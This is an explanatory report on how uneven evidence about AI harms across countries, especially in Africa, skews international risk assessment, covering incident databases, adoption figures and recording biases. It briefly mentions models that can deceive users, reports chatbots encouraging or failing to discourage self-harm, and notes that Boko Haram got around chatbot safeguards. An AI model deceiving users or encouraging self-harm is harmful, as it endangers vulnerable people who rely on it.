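# Uneven evidence on AI risks across the world and its effect on international risk assessment

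## What counts as evidence of AI risk, and where it comes from

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm artificial intelligence systems do or could do, to whom, and how likely it is. Two international bodies now do this work for governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems under a mandate from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, followed with a preliminary report in July 2026. Both reports synthesise other people's measurements, most of which, the Panel notes, were made in high-income, English-language settings.

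Machines have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides, according to *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026). Two invented cases show how such an error can be recorded in one place and missed in another. In the first, the error appears on a discharge sheet at a Chicago hospital. A bilingual relative notices after two days, the hospital's safety office opens a file, a local paper runs the story in English, and someone who keeps a database of AI failures adds an entry. In the second, a nurse at a clinic in rural Niger reads the same wording to a patient from a phone. The patient skips the medicine and gets worse, the family blames the illness, and nobody writes anything down. The software failed in the same way and both patients suffered the same harm, but an assessor who consults the database finds only the Chicago case.

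### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The translation fault is a *hazard*, a source of possible harm. A capability that someone could misuse, such as skill at writing malicious code, is a hazard too. *Exposure* is the opportunity for a hazard to do harm: the people, decisions or systems it can reach. *Vulnerability* is how badly the hazard hurts those exposed, given their means of preventing, absorbing and repairing harm. A patient whose pharmacist would query an odd prescription is less vulnerable than a patient with no pharmacist. Risk is a function of all three, and in the simplest version one multiplies them:

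risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. In country A, people run 2 million medical translations a year through an AI system that makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 10,000, and 1 error in 20 leads to serious injury. That gives 200 errors and 10 serious injuries a year. People in country B speak a *low-resource language*, one with little machine-readable text for training and testing AI, regardless of how many people speak it. They run only 500,000 translations a year, but the error rate is 1 in 1,000, and because there are fewer pharmacists to catch mistakes, 1 error in 5 leads to serious injury. That gives 500 errors and 100 serious injuries a year, ten times as many injuries as in country A from a quarter as many translations.

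Each of those injuries is an *AI incident*, an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm (some databases also include near harm). Whether an assessor learns of an incident depends on the *recording probability*, the chance that a harm that has happened ends up in a database or study. If that probability is 50% in A and 2% in B (again, invented figures), the records hold 5 injuries from A and 2 from B. Anyone who took those records at face value would send help to A, even though B had more injuries.

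*Aggregate exposure* is exposure summed over all countries and over the time a hazard goes uncorrected. In the example, it grows by 2.5 million translations each year the fault stays in the software, so it depends on how soon somebody notices the fault as well as on the number of users.

The multiplication suits harms frequent enough to count, but it is much less useful for rare and very large ones. For example, nobody has a yearly rate for how often *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, help novices make biological weapons. For such dangers, assessors have to estimate the hazard term from laboratory tests and argument.

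### Six kinds of evidence and their producers

| Kind of evidence | Who usually produces it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Bodies that keep databases, such as the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | That a harm has happened at least once |
| Model tests | AI developers, university groups, and AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) | What a model can do under set conditions |
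| Field studies | Universities, hospitals, civil society groups | How a system works among real users |
| Official statistics | National and regional statistical offices | How many people or firms use AI, and what happens to jobs and wages |
| Usage data | AI developers, software companies, web-traffic firms | How many people a system reaches |
| Expert judgement | Assessment panels and forecasting groups | How likely something is that has left no record yet |

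No single type of evidence covers the whole risk formula. Incident records can prove that a hazard is real without showing how common it is. For example, Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited. They rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory for risks that may come with future capabilities.

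Much of the evidence in the table comes from companies. The Panel reports that developers largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. Monitoring after release also depends on developers. They can publish anonymised summaries of how people use their chatbots, but the industry has no common standard for doing so, and developers may see nothing at all once people download a model to run on their own machines. European Union law will require providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market to report serious incidents, which will improve the records for Europe but may do little to improve those for the clinic in Niger.

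### Model risk and deployment risk

Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, distinguishes two kinds of risk that safety discussions often conflate. *Model risk* comes from what a model can do, such as deceive its users or help with a cyberattack. *Deployment risk* comes from how a system works in a particular place, language and institution. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers and an automated welfare system with no way to appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause this second kind of harm, because the tests don't cover the setting in which it is used.

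The benefits of AI also depend on where it is used. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Panel credits the patients' saved sight to the software combined with an existing care network that made sure they got treatment. The same software would be just as accurate but much less beneficial where no clinic could treat the people it flags, and no test of the image classifier would show the difference.

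The two are harder to separate than Orembo suggests. A mistranslated drug name is partly a model failure, and a laboratory in California could find it with a good test set and a few fluent speakers. But the laboratory could not find out whether the nurse would catch the mistake, whether the patient would have anywhere to complain, or whether people use the tool for prescriptions at all. Someone has to collect those facts where people use the system. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. That gap is likely to widen as the setting differs more from the one the testers had in mind.

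For risks that come from the model itself, where the testing is done matters less. If testers in London establish that a model gives real help with a pathogen, the finding also holds in Lagos, and Nigeria benefits without paying for the test. This is the best argument for concentrating scarce expertise in a few places, but it does not apply to credit scoring.

### The evidence dilemma

Evidence also takes time, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people open to serious harm. The Panel adopts the same term and puts more weight on the danger of waiting, because the evidence may arrive too late for the decisions it was meant to inform.

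Evidence about AI systems can become outdated before it is published. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace holds and a field study takes two years from design to publication, the newest systems at publication will handle tasks roughly 11 to 64 times as long as the systems the researchers observed could. The study's findings about how nurses or loan officers behave may still hold, but it is unlikely to be right about what the software can do.

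The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and points to tests that change as models improve, methods for examining a model's inner workings, and continuous monitoring after release. All three need money and access, so the countries that already have evidence are likely to benefit first. A government with no local data faces a harder choice between continuing to wait and acting on findings from abroad. Orembo warns about the second option, because a transparency report can be a reasonable instrument where courts, regulators and a free press impose consequences for what it discloses, but can achieve nothing in a country without them.

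### Where AI is built

In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models (55 per cent), those in China 35 (33 per cent) and those in the rest of the world 13 (12 per cent), by the count the Panel uses. Private firms built 91 per cent of the notable models. Computing power is even more concentrated. The United States had 75 per cent of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent. Both counts are imprecise, because "notable" is a judgement and secret clusters are left out, but no plausible correction would make either distribution even.

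These figures matter for evidence of risk because whoever builds a model tests it first and can decide who else may test it. Orembo reports that Costa Rica's science minister argued at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, that concentrating AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks.

### Where people use it

The use of AI has spread much further than the building of it. The figures with the widest coverage come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code) in 147 economies. Its newest estimates, released on 21 September 2026, cover the second quarter of the year. The table takes them from two news reports: *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, and a report from the Thai service RYT9 (2026) on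 the continued rise in use worldwide. South Africa's figure is for the first quarter and comes from the South African site IT-Online. The figures for Brazil, India and Kenya are older and come from Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the paper in which Microsoft's researchers set out the method.

| Economy or group | Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | Period | Source |
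|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | Second quarter 2026 | RYT9 |
| Singapore | 64.3% | Second quarter 2026 | RYT9 |
| South Korea | 40.6% | Second quarter 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| United States | 33.0% | Second quarter 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Global North | 28.8% | Second quarter 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| World | 18.8% | Second quarter 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Global South | 16.2% | Second quarter 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Thailand | 13.4% | Second quarter 2026 | RYT9 |
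| South Africa | 23.1% | First quarter 2026 | IT-Online |
| Brazil | 15.6% | First half 2025 | Misra and colleagues |
| India | 14.2% | First half 2025 | Misra and colleagues |
| Kenya | 7.8% | First half 2025 | Misra and colleagues |

"Global South" is the usual loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the gap between the two groups at 12.1 percentage points for January to March, up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025. It was 12.6 in the second-quarter figures.

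The share of people who use AI in a region is a poor guide to how many users live there. A world average of 18.8% implies that only about a fifth of working-age people live in what Microsoft calls the Global North. The other four fifths use AI at a lower rate, 16.2%, but make up roughly two thirds of all users. A Global South of that size must include China, where Misra and colleagues estimated more than 195 million users in 2025. The United States and China build most of the notable models, and high-income countries supply most of the evidence about effects, but most of the people exposed live elsewhere or in China, which Microsoft observes only in part.

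National averages also hide how common AI use is among people who are online. Misra and colleagues estimate AI use separately for some economies. In the 15 least connected of these, 9% of working-age people use AI, but the share rises to 23% among those with internet access, compared with 20% among those with internet access in the other economies.

### Which countries the usage figures leave out

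Microsoft observes AI use mainly on Windows desktops and tablets. Misra and colleagues take the share of those users who visit an AI service, multiply it by the share of people with such a device, and scale the result up to account for mobile phones. In a country where most people go online by phone, the estimate depends mostly on this scaling. It also doesn't measure how much people use AI. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that one visit to any of 19 tracked services counts the same as daily use.

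Only 111 of the 147 economies have their own estimate. The other 36 are assigned a regional average, and 29 of those are in sub-Saharan Africa, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Ethiopia, Sudan, Tanzania, Uganda and four of their neighbours share one figure, 6.37%. Nigeria has the same 8.71% as Togo and Mali. The averages lead to some odd results. For example, the full table of Misra and colleagues puts AI use among Ugandans with internet access at 66%, higher than in Singapore, because it divides the East African average by Uganda's low rate of internet access. Yemen and North Korea are missing from the table, and the researchers warn that their data for Russia, Iran and part of China are thin.

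Web-traffic data give some idea of where to trust these numbers. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) uses counts of visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to estimate that use in the countries of the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-linked group, rose from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% a year later. Its estimate for Singapore was 63%, close to Microsoft's 63.4% for the first quarter of 2026. The match is reassuring, though partly luck, because the two methods use different populations as their base. Estimates for poorer regions agree less. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but in Microsoft's 2025 data, 17 of the 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries with their own estimates were already above 10%. Without agreement on how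 many people in a country use chatbots, assessors can hardly say how many have been harmed by them.

### Three reasons for a blank

An assessor might find no evidence of AI harm in a country for any of three reasons, which people often conflate.

Sometimes nobody has collected the data. The clinic in Niger keeps no record of the mistranslation, and Microsoft gets too little traffic from Nigeria to make a national estimate. Filling these gaps requires new data collection through surveys, field studies, or staff assigned to take complaints.

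In other cases the data exist, but their owner does not share them. Developers hold test results and usage logs that assessors could use to answer many of their questions, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Funding more research will not make these data available. Disclosure rules or negotiated access might, though negotiated access is fragile because, as Orembo points out, the AI safety institutes see unreleased models largely through voluntary arrangements with the companies.

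A government may also have access to the findings but no one who can interpret them, in which case it needs experts. According to the Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Orembo doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could staff its own testing body and proposes a shared one under the African Union.

Confusing these situations wastes money. A disclosure law cannot produce records that the clinic never made, and a ministry gains little from a 200-page test report if it has no one to read it. Newly trained evaluators cannot test a model if the developer refuses them access. One country can easily have all three problems with the same chatbot, and fixing only the cheapest one may leave the assessor with no more evidence than before.

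## Incident databases and the harms recorded in Africa

The two best-known public records of AI harm are the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD runs, and the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from the public. Iradukunda (2026) reports in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* that from February 2020 to July 2026, African countries averaged about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD monitor and about 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database, although more than 1.5 billion people live on the continent. AI may have done little harm there so far, or the harm may rarely be recorded in a database. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how incidents are found and added.

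### How an event becomes an entry

The OECD monitor is automated and draws on news. A platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 of each day's events concern AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out how the software has handled them since November 2024:

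1. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (harm happened), hazards (harm plausibly could happen) and unrelated events.
2. The models classify each article separately, and if most articles disagree with the label on the event, the event takes theirs.
3. Another model writes a title and a summary and names the country, using three articles from different outlets.
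4. The software compares the summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges those that match.

New articles can be added to an entry for four days. After that, coverage of a follow-up such as a lawsuit is likely to become a second entry for the same harm.

This produces a large and rather loose collection. In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The newest entries included a fake image of the Egyptian actress Nabila Ebeid looking too ill to stand unaided, listed as an incident, and Elon Musk's warning that AI could drive humanity to extinction, listed as a hazard located in the United States. One African entry, the OECD's *African Security Forum Addresses AI and Autonomous Systems Risks* (2026), is about a conference in Kigali where policymakers discussed military AI.

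People do most of this work in the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Under the database's editing rules, editors normally add any further article about the same event to the existing entry, however late it appears. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that by mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit what they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to follow news in other languages.

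Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database as of May 2024. The most frequent sources were the *Guardian*, the *Verge* and the *New York Times*.

### Why Africa's share differs threefold

Both databases rely mainly on news and probably draw on many of the same stories, yet Africa's share is about three times as high in the AI Incident Database as in the OECD's. The obvious explanation is that the AI Incident Database puts more effort into finding African incidents. Iradukunda notes that it scans regional sources, including African news outlets and fact-checking services. If that explains the difference, the OECD's 1.3% partly reflects where its software gets its news.

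But a share can also be high because the total is small. The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents in mid-2026, excluding hazards, and 1.3% of that is about 120. For the AI Incident Database, 4.2% of 1,460 incidents is about 61. These figures are rough because the published shares are averages over six years, but they suggest that the automated OECD monitor has about twice as many African incidents as the hand-edited database, even though Africa accounts for a smaller share of the monitor's entries.

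Many of the other entries in the monitor are duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, three individual cases remained. A story that American newspapers follow for months probably produces more duplicates than one that a Zambian paper covers once. If, hypothetically, each incident outside Africa generated two entries on average and each African incident only one, removing the duplicates alone would raise Africa's share of the monitor from 1.3% to 2.6%. That is about halfway to the AI Incident Database's figure in proportional terms.

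The threefold difference is good evidence that the method affects the share, but it doesn't measure how many more incidents further searching would find. A better test would be to run the OECD's software on the African sources that the AI Incident Database scans, and count the new incidents.

The African entries that do exist mostly concern deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda thinks a plausible reason is that these harms are easier to discover than those that are diffuse or happen inside institutions.

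### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a funnel with six filters.

*Detection* requires someone to be able to notice the harm. A market trader who gets too low a score from a credit model sees only a refusal. *Attribution* requires someone to recognise the AI system's part in the harm. In the invented case from Niger, attribution failed because the family blamed the illness. *Recording* requires someone to create a record and the record to survive. The Human Rights Research Center reports that countries in East Africa and the Horn of Africa have no mechanism for reporting AI incidents, so even a patient who suspected the software would have no obvious place to complain.

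*Disclosure* requires that the record reaches someone willing to report it, and companies seldom are. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Governments can also withhold information. CIPESA, a group that studies technology policy in East and Southern Africa, puts known investment in camera networks and related systems at more than $470 million in Nigeria and $219 million in Kenya in *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, and notes that surveillance spending is often secret. A government that hides its spending on facial recognition is unlikely to publish cases in which the cameras misidentified people.

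*Capture* requires that the database picks up the report, which is much more likely for an article in the *Guardian* than for a radio bulletin in Hausa. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. *Scope*, finally, requires that the report fits the database's definition of an incident, which is hard for slow harms with no specific date. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the operator eventually replaces it, without anyone having named the pattern.

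Because a case has to pass all six filters to enter the database, modest losses at each one compound. As an invented example, suppose 80% of cases pass each filter in one country and 50% in another. The database would record 26% (0.8⁶) of cases from the first country but only 1.6% (0.5⁶) from the second, so a harm in the second country would be about 17 times less likely to be recorded. Fixing one filter would not help much. If every case in the second country passed one filter and the other five stayed at 50%, the database would still record only 3.1% of cases.

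This arithmetic assumes that every harm has the same chance of passing each filter, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that half the harms are dramatic and pass each filter 90% of the time, while the other half are quiet and pass each one 10% of the time. The average is still 50% per filter, but now 27% of all harms reach the database, and virtually all of those are dramatic. A record can therefore be fairly complete for fake videos of celebrities and almost empty for credit scoring, even in the same country. Filters of this kind could explain the large proportion of deepfakes and scams among African entries, but these may also be the most common harms.

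### What a count can and cannot show

The six filters together determine the recording probability, one of three quantities behind any number in an incident database:

count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × recording probability

An analyst cannot work out the other three quantities from the count alone. The roughly 120 African incidents in the OECD monitor could come from 12,000 harms, 1% of which were recorded, or from 240 harms, 50% of which were recorded. To find all three, the analyst needs outside information about at least two of the quantities on the right.

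Population is the simplest proxy for exposure to AI. Africa has roughly 18% of the world's people, so its 1.3% share of the OECD monitor is about a fourteenth of what an even spread by population would produce. But Africans use AI less than the world average, as the Microsoft estimates for Kenya and its neighbours suggest, so Africa's share of AI users is a fairer measure of exposure. The table uses three invented values for that share to show how much the comparison depends on it.

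| Basis for comparison | Africa's share | Shortfall in the OECD monitor (1.3%) | Shortfall in the AI Incident Database (4.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | About 18% | 14-fold | 4.3-fold |
| AI users, high guess (invented) | 10% | 7.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| AI users, middle guess (invented) | 7% | 5.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| AI users, low guess (invented) | 4% | 3.1-fold | None |

With the middle guess, more than half of the apparent shortfall disappears in both databases. With the low guess, the AI Incident Database has about as many African incidents as expected. Citing the population comparison as proof of bias therefore overstates the case, probably by a lot.

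However, the comparison with users is biased in the other direction, because people can suffer harm from AI without using it, for example when a bank's model refuses them a loan or a camera misidentifies them. Iradukunda adds that people outside Africa could use AI to attack targets there. Harm per use may also be higher where systems work badly in local languages and fewer professionals catch the errors. If each African user suffered twice as much harm as users elsewhere (also an invented figure), the middle guess that Africa has 7% of users would imply that it suffers 13% of the harm, and the shortfalls would rise back to 10-fold and 3-fold. The OECD monitor has a shortfall under every assumption here, but whether the AI Incident Database has one depends on numbers that somebody would have to measure.

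India's share of recorded incidents is also low. By Agarwal and Nene's count, India accounted for 2.3% of the incidents in AIAAIC, a third database, in May 2024, while the United States accounted for 46.9%. India has nearly as many people as Africa and a large English-language press, so publishing in English is evidently not enough to get a country's harms recorded.

### A framework that allows for not knowing

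Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use such databases without treating their counts as measurements. An analyst begins with a *monitoring question* that specifies the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For the invented clinic, the analyst might ask how many of the patients in rural Niger who receive machine-translated medical instructions receive a dangerously wrong one each year. Keeping to this question prevents the analyst from counting translation errors one year and injuries the next, or from dividing the number of injuries in Niger by the number of people who use chatbots for homework.

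The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

- *Tier 1:* a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings.
- *Tier 2:* an estimate assembled from several partial sources. Incident databases supply only a minimum here, since the true harm cannot be lower than what they already record.
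- *Tier 3:* a plausible range from experts.
- *Tier 4:* abstention, for cases in which the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or the experts cannot agree.

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per unit of exposure, and the two trends together place the question in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
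|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the data cannot distinguish the trends reliably, the question is *unclassifiable*. The analyst can also attach an uncertainty factor to each estimate. A factor of two means the true value probably lies between half and double the estimate. A simulation then turns these factors into a probability for each category.

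The main worked example is about Americans who sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published information on how often its models responded badly. Mengesha and colleagues combined this with user numbers and market shares, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations therefore grew by two thirds, while the rate of bad responses fell from about 60% to 33%. The simulation gave a 59% chance of "mitigating", a 10% chance of "escalating" and a 32% chance of "unclassifiable".

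For the same question, the AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025. A few of these summarised many cases, but the database still contained only a small part of the estimated 4 million bad responses, even though they occurred in a country whose press covers AI more than almost any other. Better news coverage of Africa would add little evidence about private harms of this kind. To estimate the number for Kenya, an analyst would instead need to know how many Kenyans use chatbots and how often the chatbots respond badly in Swahili.

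The framework works less well for deliberate harm. Attackers don't announce their attempts and nobody reports the ones that fail, so exposure is very hard to estimate. Two of the other worked cases, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, were unclassifiable. Deepfakes, scams and fraud make up most of the African entries, so an analyst who applied the framework to Africa would have to abstain from classifying much of the existing evidence.

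Abstention does prevent people from mistaking missing data for an absence of harm. Mengesha and colleagues regard it as a valid finding that can direct money towards monitoring, but whether it does so depends on who reads the result. A ministry with a fixed budget may well spend it on whatever is labelled "escalating" and leave the unclassifiable questions for next year. The places with the least data would then again be the last to receive funding.

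### Whether trends remove the bias

The framework compares two periods partly because a constant bias cancels out. Dividing one year's count by the previous year's gives:

change in count = change in exposure × change in harm per unit of exposure × change in recording probability

If the recording probability stays the same, the last term equals one, so the count changes in proportion to the harm even if the database holds only 1% of cases. Mengesha and colleagues claim this only for stable biases under a fixed measurement protocol.

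Recorded incidents reliably show the trend in harms only if the probability of recording stays steady, and this condition is hard to meet. Suppose harms in a country rise from 10,000 to 15,000 in a year (all figures in this paragraph are invented). At a steady recording probability of 1%, the count correctly rises by half, from 100 to 150. If a new fact-checking group raises the probability to 3%, the count jumps to 450. If instead a newspaper closes and the probability drops to 0.5%, the count falls to 75, and harm appears to have fallen by a quarter. Trends are least reliable in countries that record the smallest share of harms, because small changes in that share have a large effect on the count. Two extra percentage points triple the count in a country that records 1% of harms but add only 4% in a country that records half of them.

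The way incidents are recorded changed during the years covered by the African shares. The OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifiers with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries to match. The AI Incident Database collected its early incidents through keyword searches, in which a person opened relevant links from the first three pages of Google results. The consultancy RockCyber attributes a dip in the database's intake in 2022 to a limit on collection, not to fewer incidents. Media attention changes too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes two opposing effects: public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes individual failures less newsworthy. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger.

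One partial remedy is to divide the number of incidents by the total amount of news about AI, which corrects for a general surge of interest. The OECD notes that incidents have declined by that measure, even as they seem to get more attention. An analyst could do the same for each country, but this would not correct for a change in what journalists investigate. CIPESA found that coverage of digital public infrastructure in Eastern Africa focused mainly on the government and its announcements. More AI coverage of that kind would increase the total amount of news without revealing more harms.

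Worldwide totals can also mislead when recording rates stay the same. For example, harms in country A might fall from 1,000 to 800, with half of them entering the database, while harms in country B rise from 1,000 to 1,600, with only 2% entering it. The database would show a 17% drop, from 520 to 432, although actual harms rose by 20%, from 2,000 to 2,400. The trend within each country is accurate, but the combined trend is not, because each harm in country A is 25 times as likely to be recorded. A worldwide trend therefore mostly reflects the countries that record well, and an analyst who wants to remove the geographic bias has to estimate harms in each region separately before adding them up.

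### What newspapers cover in six countries

Both databases depend on news, so they will reflect differences in what national media report. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared coverage in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa from January 2022 to October 2024. They collected 31,252 articles, used the language model GPT-4o to find those that described negative effects of AI, and sorted the effects into seven categories of risk. This left 12,385 articles, nearly two thirds of them American.

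| Country | Articles on socioeconomic and environmental harm | Articles on malicious use | Articles on discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Coverage differed significantly between countries in every category except privacy and security. South African outlets paid the most attention to inequality, jobs and the environment, and considerably less to malicious use. In the incident databases, by contrast, deepfakes and scams are the most common African entries. The scope filter could explain much of this difference, since a newspaper can report on widening inequality but a database editor can hardly log it as an incident. An assessor who used only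 the databases would therefore be misled about what South African journalists consider important.

The comparison has limits. The percentages measure concern rather than local harm, because an article in a Johannesburg paper may discuss job losses in California. The sample also includes only free English-language articles, which leaves out the South African press in isiZulu and Afrikaans and the Indian press in Hindi. Allaham and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they lack the local expertise to explain the national differences. Their search terms may have narrowed the sample further, since 31 of the 40 came from *New York Times* articles and the other nine from reports in the AI Incident Database. The search might have missed a story about an abusive loan app if it didn't use the vocabulary of American technology reporting. South Africa alone, with its unusually large English-language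 press, cannot represent the other 53 African countries.

### When researchers leave out the country

Studies built on incident databases can lose geographic information even where it exists. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents in which AI had harmed children or credibly threatened to. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They did not code incidents by country, so they could not give a geographic distribution. They warn that the data probably under-represent children in regions with little reporting.

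They found that the main failure in 779 of the incidents (59%) was in how people had deployed, governed or relied on the system, while in 196 (15%) the model itself had malfunctioned. School rules, age checks and regulators differ greatly between countries, so the pattern of harm probably differs too, but nobody can check this in the published figures. The gap would be fairly easy to fill. The OECD's software already assigns a country to its entries, so a rough distribution for 86% of the incidents would require little more than a count. The AI Incident Database would take more work, because Agarwal and Nene found in 2024 that it had no field for the country affected.

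### Proposals for local reporting

According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York had laws that specifically required AI incident reports, with New York's requirement starting in 2027. The two American laws cover only the most severe events at a few frontier developers, and none of the three laws requires authorities to publish the reports. African countries can therefore expect little information from existing laws, and several authors have proposed ways to collect it locally.

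Iradukunda wants funders to support African journalists, researchers and civil society groups who can document harms, and wants governments to set up national monitoring and share the results across borders. Other countries could also benefit, because developers sell the same models everywhere and a failure that surfaces first in Africa, such as Boko Haram's ability to get around chatbots' safeguards, can serve as a warning elsewhere. However, a government that keeps its surveillance spending secret is a poor choice to investigate wrongful arrests involving its own cameras, so independent groups would have to cover those.

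Another approach is to have existing regulators collect reports of AI incidents. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends this for India, which has no general AI law and no clear plan for one. Telecoms companies already answer to a regulator, so the government would not have to build a new institution. An African country could copy the idea fairly quickly, but it would learn only about failures in phone networks unless the regulators of clinics and lenders did the same. Agarwal and Nene also propose common reporting standards under the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and software that reports its own failures automatically. Automatic reports would not depend on journalists, who are in short supply, but they would miss any harm the software cannot detect. For example, a program that mistranslates "antibiotic" would probably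 not register the error.

At an illustrative $30,000 per researcher per year, three researchers in each of 20 African countries would cost $1.8 million a year. If each team documented 50 incidents a year, they would record 1,000 incidents at $1,800 each, several times as many African cases as the two databases have accumulated since 2020. Africa's share of recorded incidents would jump in the first year even if actual harm had not changed, which would distort the trend. The teams would need to publish their staff numbers and the sources they searched so that analysts could tell whether an increase came from more searching or more harm.

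Even well-funded incident reporting would miss harms that are too private or diffuse for anyone to report. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from the companies to study these harms. A survey can measure both exposure and harm. Estimating a harm that affects 1% of adults to within 0.3 percentage points takes a simple random sample of about 4,200 people, which would cost $63,000 per country at a hypothetical $15 per interview. But respondents can report only what they have noticed and attributed to AI, so a survey would still miss the patient in Niger.

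Finding that case would require checking the system's output directly. A pharmacist who speaks the patients' language could review a random sample of the translations that clinics actually use, whether or not anyone had complained. If the pharmacist found no dangerous errors in 3,000 translations, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000. The review would be slow and would cover only one use of one system, but it would provide an error rate, which news reports cannot.

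## Safety tests in languages other than English

Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) carried out a check much like the pharmacist's in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*. Their study is the original source of the finding that a machine translated "antibiotics" into the Tigrinya word for "insecticide". Tigrinya has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The researchers also tested Amharic, another Ethiopian language.

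The researchers put 1,000 English sentences through Google Translate, 500 for each language. Half came from World Health Organization material for the public and half from discharge notes at a Boston hospital. Native speakers marked whether each translation kept the meaning, and rated the clinical danger of any error on a scale from insignificant to life-threatening. A physician who speaks both languages then checked the labels.

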